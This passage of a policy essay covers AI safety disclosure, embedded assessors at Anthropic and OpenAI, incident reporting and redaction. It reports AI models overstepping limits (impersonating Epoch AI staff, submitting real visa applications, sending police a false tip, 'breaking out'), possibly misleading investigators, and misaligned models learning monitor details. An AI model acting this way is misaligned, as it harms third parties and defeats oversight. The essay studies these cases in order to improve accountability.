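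*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that even the best outside assessments developers had accepted until recently lacked features that are standard in older industries, such as auditors' extensive use of unpublished information. An assessor who sees only a finished report may spot a contradiction in it but is unlikely to discover that the company left out a test. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that could withstand deception. If assessors stated which level they had reached, readers would have some idea which row of the table above applied.

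Two developers have since given outside assessors much more access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had begun to receive employee-level access. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

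OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The terms vary a good deal, as the table shows.

| Assessor | What it examines | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto, but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Must approve publication |
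| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Can redact confidential information, request a delay and decline to confirm what staff said |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |
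| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Can redact confidential information and request a delay |

The public should therefore see results from all the assessors except perhaps SecureBio, although ITPro notes that Goodfire's primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Readers will also learn something about what is missing. METR may publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Under Apollo's terms, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

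These rights to complain make omissions from a company's report more informative. From the report alone, readers can't tell whether the company left something out to protect a trade secret or to hide a disaster. If an assessor has seen the omitted material, readers have reason to suspect the company more when the assessor objects to the omission and less when the assessor doesn't. This brings reporting somewhat closer to the conditions that Grossman and Milgrom described, without requiring the company to publish the secret.

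The quality of the checking still depends on what assessors can see. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where employees message each other. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which would discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

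Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams, and that the company admits METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Mowshowitz is more positive: he considers the four organisations good choices and is glad that OpenAI invited them without being forced to, but he agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

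A narrow assessment can still be good evidence on the question it covers. If Apollo finds no sign that OpenAI's models have tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use, readers should become more confident that the models have not done so, but not much more confident that OpenAI can keep out hackers or prevent fraud, which Apollo is not assessing. Readers could be misled if "independently assessed" appears in a headline without the scope of the assessment.

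Assessors can also lack time. METR and Redwood Research had only six days on site when they investigated the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. The Next Web reported in September that the investigators could not rule out that the model they used had misled them, since a version of it had taken part in the incident. The company they were investigating had supplied that model and paid for the investigation.

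Even with full access, an assessor has a reason to be lenient if the company can choose a different one next year. The EU partly addresses this with a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June 2026, whose members are not chosen by developers. The panel can issue an alert about a dangerous model, which allows the European Commission to use its investigative powers. In California, according to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom has signed one law on how outside organisations can verify AI systems and another that creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. A company could still choose its auditor from the register, but the auditor would have to meet those standards.

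Such standards will be difficult to set because few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked on more than one side. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. An adviser to the project now works at OpenAI, and a fourth person works at Transluce. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few qualified auditors, so requiring auditors to publish their ties may be more practical, as Singer and colleagues did in their list of authors.

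## What should stay confidential

The outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI see material that neither company will publish, and some of it should stay private. The public has a claim to evidence, but other considerations can outweigh it. Developers usually give one of three reasons for withholding material: publishing it could help attackers, reveal commercial secrets, or make people less willing to record what went wrong. Each is a good reason to withhold some material, but rarely a whole report.

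### Help for attackers

Once a developer publishes the details of a weakness in its model, it cannot take them back. Someone who learns how to get a forbidden answer out of a model can use the method within minutes, while the repair may take weeks. The method may also work on models from other companies, which may not have heard of it. If people have downloaded a model to run on their own computers, the developer may never be able to repair those copies.

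Even a description of a safeguard can help attackers, because if they know what a monitor looks for, they know what to hide. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that misaligned models could use such descriptions too. This is plausible because developers train models on text from the internet.

Some details about safety are more useful to an attacker than others. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A company can usually explain how it trains a model to follow written principles without exposing a weak point. Disclosing the exact set-up of an internal monitor is riskier, so they propose that companies share it with trusted outsiders through secure channels and publish only a redacted or general account.

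When someone defeats a safeguard, the most dangerous detail to publish is normally how they did it. The public does not need that detail, but it does need to know that the safeguard failed, how often, who was harmed and what the developer changed.

Whether to publish failure rates is harder to decide. Suppose a filter stops 98 of every 100 attempts and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, so an attacker who knows the failure rate can work out that repeated attempts will probably succeed. If the developer closes each account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 10% per account. The developer could publish that combined result and keep the attempt limit confidential. Readers would then know how well the protection works, and an attacker would learn little that they could not discover by trying.

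Security researchers have long handled software flaws in a similar way, telling the program's maker privately and publishing after the repair. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes Gold Eagle, a new American clearinghouse for sharing flaws that advanced AI models find. The Treasury helps to manage it. The comparison with AI safeguards is imperfect because a software patch can close a flaw completely, whereas a retrained filter may only fail less often, so a developer that waited for a perfect repair might never publish.

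### Commercial secrets

Training an advanced model is very expensive, and a competitor that learned how to do it could avoid much of the cost. Companies that could not protect their discoveries might invest less in making them, including discoveries about safety. Reports can also reveal more than a company intends. Charnock and colleagues note that details of how a company divides its computing power could expose its research plans, and that describing a model's relation to others could reveal a training run long before release. They also identify a risk to the public. If one company reports that it has moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals may rush to do the same.

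A developer can report on safety without disclosing these details. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for dividing information between recipients, suggests that an incident report describe the dangerous use but omit the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Charnock and colleagues would let companies first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model is related to others, then publish the information after a short delay.

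Companies may also want to hide things that are merely embarrassing. One test is whether a competitor could use the information to build a better model. If so, it is a commercial secret. But if the competitor could only advertise that its own model is safer, customers and affected people have a good reason to know too. Charnock and colleagues suggest that reviewers who find a company's internal processes inadequate could keep those findings confidential, to reduce the damage to its reputation. That might persuade more companies to let reviewers in, but people exposed to the risks have a strong interest in knowing what the reviewers found.

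Leading developers already give rivals some safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the six members of that industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for the safety and security purposes listed in the agreement. The agreement shows that companies can separate safety information from most of their commercial secrets when they trust the recipient.

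Sharing more widely is harder. The Open Secure AI Alliance formed in July 2026 to share safety and security tools, and more than 100 companies and other organisations have joined. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Mark Weatherford of Nvidia, the chip company that announced the alliance, acknowledged that market pressure would lead some members to ask whether sharing was best for them. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not joined.

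### Candour and near misses

The third reason for confidentiality applies most strongly to near misses, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines as events that could have caused harm but did not. Often only the staff involved know that anything happened, and they may not write about it frankly if their words could end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Their managers may even stop looking for problems. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose safety test results could deter some developers from testing rigorously.

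The fear of lawsuits is reasonable. A candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this information could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

Aviation is the usual model for confidential reporting. Pilots can report mistakes in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NASA still puts many of the reports in a public database after removing identifying details.

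Anonymity would work less well for AI than for aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few leading AI developers, and Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers might identify a company from the tests it describes. An anonymous report also does little to help people decide which developer to trust, even if it teaches engineers a lot.

Some organisations are candid without legal protection. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for non-existent answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Nobody was harmed and no law required a report, but both organisations published one in November. Trajectory even disclosed that a manager's medical leave had left a gap in oversight. Neely (2026) argues in *Incident reports as the practical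 AI regulator* that each was candid because it knew the other would publish. A large developer that discovers a near miss on its own systems faces no such pressure.

The larger companies have been slower. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that OpenAI and others often took weeks or months to disclose cases of AI agents breaking out. It is unclear whether stronger legal protection would have made them quicker.

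### Should companies have to report near misses?

The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary reporting generally suits near misses better than mandatory reporting. It argues that broad rules would overwhelm officials with unimportant reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, instead recommends expanding mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends requiring independent investigations of the most serious cases.

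The dispute depends partly on what counts as a near miss. In May and August 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so it found and submitted the real one. The department processed none of the applications. On a definition based on harm, this was at most a near miss. But under voluntary federal guidance published in October, a model's significant uninstructed action is a "control incident" if it compromises the operator's controls, whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. Hoefer thinks the visa applications fit that description.

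A purely voluntary system for reporting near misses could therefore let a company stay silent about a model that had escaped its controls, as long as nobody was hurt. The Forum's members also have an obvious interest in keeping such reports voluntary, but the Forum's worry about the number of reports is fair. Regulators could require reports when a model crosses a boundary its developer set, and leave odd test results and false alarms to voluntary reporting.

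To encourage candour, GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which are rules that protect a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Kolt and colleagues had proposed protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme, along the lines of existing rules in environmental and financial regulation.

A narrow safe harbour might prevent a fraud victim from using a developer's report as evidence but still let her sue using other evidence, such as the model's logs. A broad one might excuse whatever the report describes, so a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting its own failures. The narrow version is safer, and it should lapse if the company reports late or leaves out something important. There is little evidence on whether this protection would make AI companies more candid, but a pilot would give regulators a chance to find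 out.

The US government has begun to move in this direction, although accounts of its plans differ. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on one by Bloomberg, says the White House's AI task force asked agencies in November to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies when AI-driven attacks overwhelm their defences. Liability relief is easier to justify for a hospital that was attacked than for the developer whose model carried out the attack, because the developer had more control over the risk.

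### Who should receive what

Kolt and colleagues would give only governments the details of a developer's models, training runs and planned applications. Governments, other developers and independent experts would receive risk assessments, incident and near-miss reports, evidence of dangerous abilities and accounts of safeguards. A developer would have to contribute information to receive any, which gives companies a reason to join. The experts would need to be able to keep this information confidential. The public is not among the recipients, although the proposal assumes developers will continue to publish documents such as system cards.

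Charnock and colleagues do include the public. Their proposal covers models that companies use internally for sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data. Companies would publish a general report, redacted where necessary, and give the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. They would do so every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. Four questions take priority:

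- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The main weakness of this proposal is that companies would, for now, decide which answers to publish. The table shows a suggested division that is more definite and adds the public to the recipients Kolt and colleagues had in mind.

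| Information | Public | Other developers | Regulator and independent assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safeguard's failure, the harm and the remedy | Summary after the repair, or by a fixed date | Prompt notice | Full account |
| How to defeat the safeguard | Withheld | Enough to test their own models | Full method |
| Model design and training | Broad description, including kinds of data | Same as public | Full detail for the regulator, what they need for assessors |
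| Models used internally | Kinds of task, safeguards, extent of human review | Same as public | Details of systems and access |
| Minor near misses | Yearly totals and lessons | Lessons, without company names | Individual reports |
| Employees' names and messages | Withheld | Withheld | Only if an investigation needs them |

Other developers need their own column because they often share the same weaknesses. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, complain that people report flaws affecting many companies to only one of them. Their system, FLARE-AI, is meant to send one report to everyone who needs it, but when it launched in July only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports. GovAI also wants regulators to ensure that lessons reach the whole industry and to check that companies carry out their plans to fix failures.

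Developers should tell anyone directly affected by an incident before they tell the public. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of the incident in early October. The police criticised the delay, but most of it came before Anthropic noticed the tip, so a notification deadline that started on discovery would have made little difference.

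### Confidential first, public later

A developer rarely knows the full cause of an incident in the first few days. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports are unreliable when deadlines assume the investigation is finished. Developers can avoid this by reporting to the regulator confidentially and in stages, as the EU Code requires for serious incidents. The company would also immediately warn people who need to protect themselves, and publish a summary once it had repaired the weakness or a fixed deadline had passed.

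The Open Secure AI Alliance has drafted a scheme for reporting AI incidents, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) says it would collect reports of incidents and near misses confidentially and focus on "learning rather than blame". Members would report cases such as an AI system entering another organisation's systems without permission, and government agencies could observe the scheme but not control it, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

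Under the proposed deadlines reported by Cybersecurity Dive, members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. The last deadline is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". The exception for legal constraints is too loose, because a company that fears a lawsuit could nearly always find a legal reason to delay. A better rule would let the exchange grant extensions for a stated period and announce each one.

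By contrast, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would have developers send a first report to the Commerce Department within seven days and add to it later. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The announcement does not mention a later report to the public.

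Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers adapt the confidential risk summaries they already prepare for state regulators and publish them with the sensitive parts redacted. Developers would then not have to write everything twice.

### One finding, written three ways

Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, discovers on 3 March that its model's filter against bank fraud has a weakness. It sends the regulator this report on 6 March:

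> Larkfield's filter fails against one way of disguising requests for help impersonating a bank. It missed 300 of 2,000 disguised requests (15%), compared with 20 of 2,000 ordinary ones (1%). Annex A contains the method, the requests and the model's answers. Over the past 90 days, 60 accounts probably used the method. Larkfield has closed them and alerted the banks concerned, which are warning their customers. A tester proposed checking for this weakness in January, but managers postponed the work until after a product launch. Annex B contains the relevant messages. Annex C explains how Larkfield is retraining the filter, which it expects to replace by 24 March.

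On 10 March it sends a notice to other developers:

> Larkfield has found a way to disguise bank-fraud requests that may get past other companies' filters. It succeeded in 15% of Larkfield's tests. Named security staff can get the method and 50 sample requests through a secure channel if they agree to use them only to test and fix their own safeguards. Larkfield asks recipients to test their models within 14 days and tell the regulator the results.

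The new filter is ready on time, and on 7 April Larkfield publishes this paragraph:

> In March, Larkfield found that its safeguard against bank fraud failed in 15% of tests using one kind of disguised request. A tester had proposed checking for this in January, but managers postponed the work until after a product launch. About 60 accounts probably used the weakness. Larkfield closed them and alerted the banks concerned. Its new filter fails in 2% of the same tests. This summary omits employees' names, details of the filter's training, and the method, which may still work on other models. The regulator has the full report, and an independent assessor has confirmed that this summary is fair. Larkfield will review the omissions by 7 October. Anyone who gets a call claiming to be from their bank can check it by hanging up and ringing the number on their card.

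Larkfield's lawyers would probably most want to delete the sentence about the postponed test, because a fraud victim could use it in court. But the sentence would not help an attacker or a competitor build anything, and readers can learn more from it about how the company treats risk than they can from the failure rate. The company can withhold the manager's name but should disclose the decision. A narrow safe harbour would make that sentence easier to publish.

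Criminals were already using the weakness, so the delay would also have left customers exposed for another month if they had waited until April for advice. This is why the banks' early warnings matter. A bank can tell customers to distrust unexpected calls without mentioning AI or explaining how the fraud works.

### Tests for an honest redaction

Readers should be able to see where a company has removed something from its report. If a company silently deletes a failed test, the report will still look complete. A black bar or a short note lets readers ask about the gap, and a rough indication of its size helps them judge whether the company removed a sentence or a chapter.

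A company that withholds part of a report should give a reason specific enough for someone to dispute. For example, it could say that the passage explains how to defeat a filter that other companies still use. Readers could then see what the harm is and infer when it might end, whereas "security" alone could cover almost anything. The company can usually give such a reason without revealing the method.

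An independent reviewer should also compare the full text with the public version and be free to say that a redaction is unjustified, as METR is at Anthropic. California's law does not require such a review.

Finally, a redaction should expire on a date or after an event, such as the repair of a weakness. Some information, such as methods for making a pathogen, will stay dangerous for decades. When a redaction of this kind expires, it should be reconsidered rather than automatically lifted, and an independent reader should confirm every year or two that the reason for it still holds. Most commercial secrets stop being sensitive much sooner. A company that withholds the name of an unannounced model, for example, can set the redaction to end on the day the model goes on sale.
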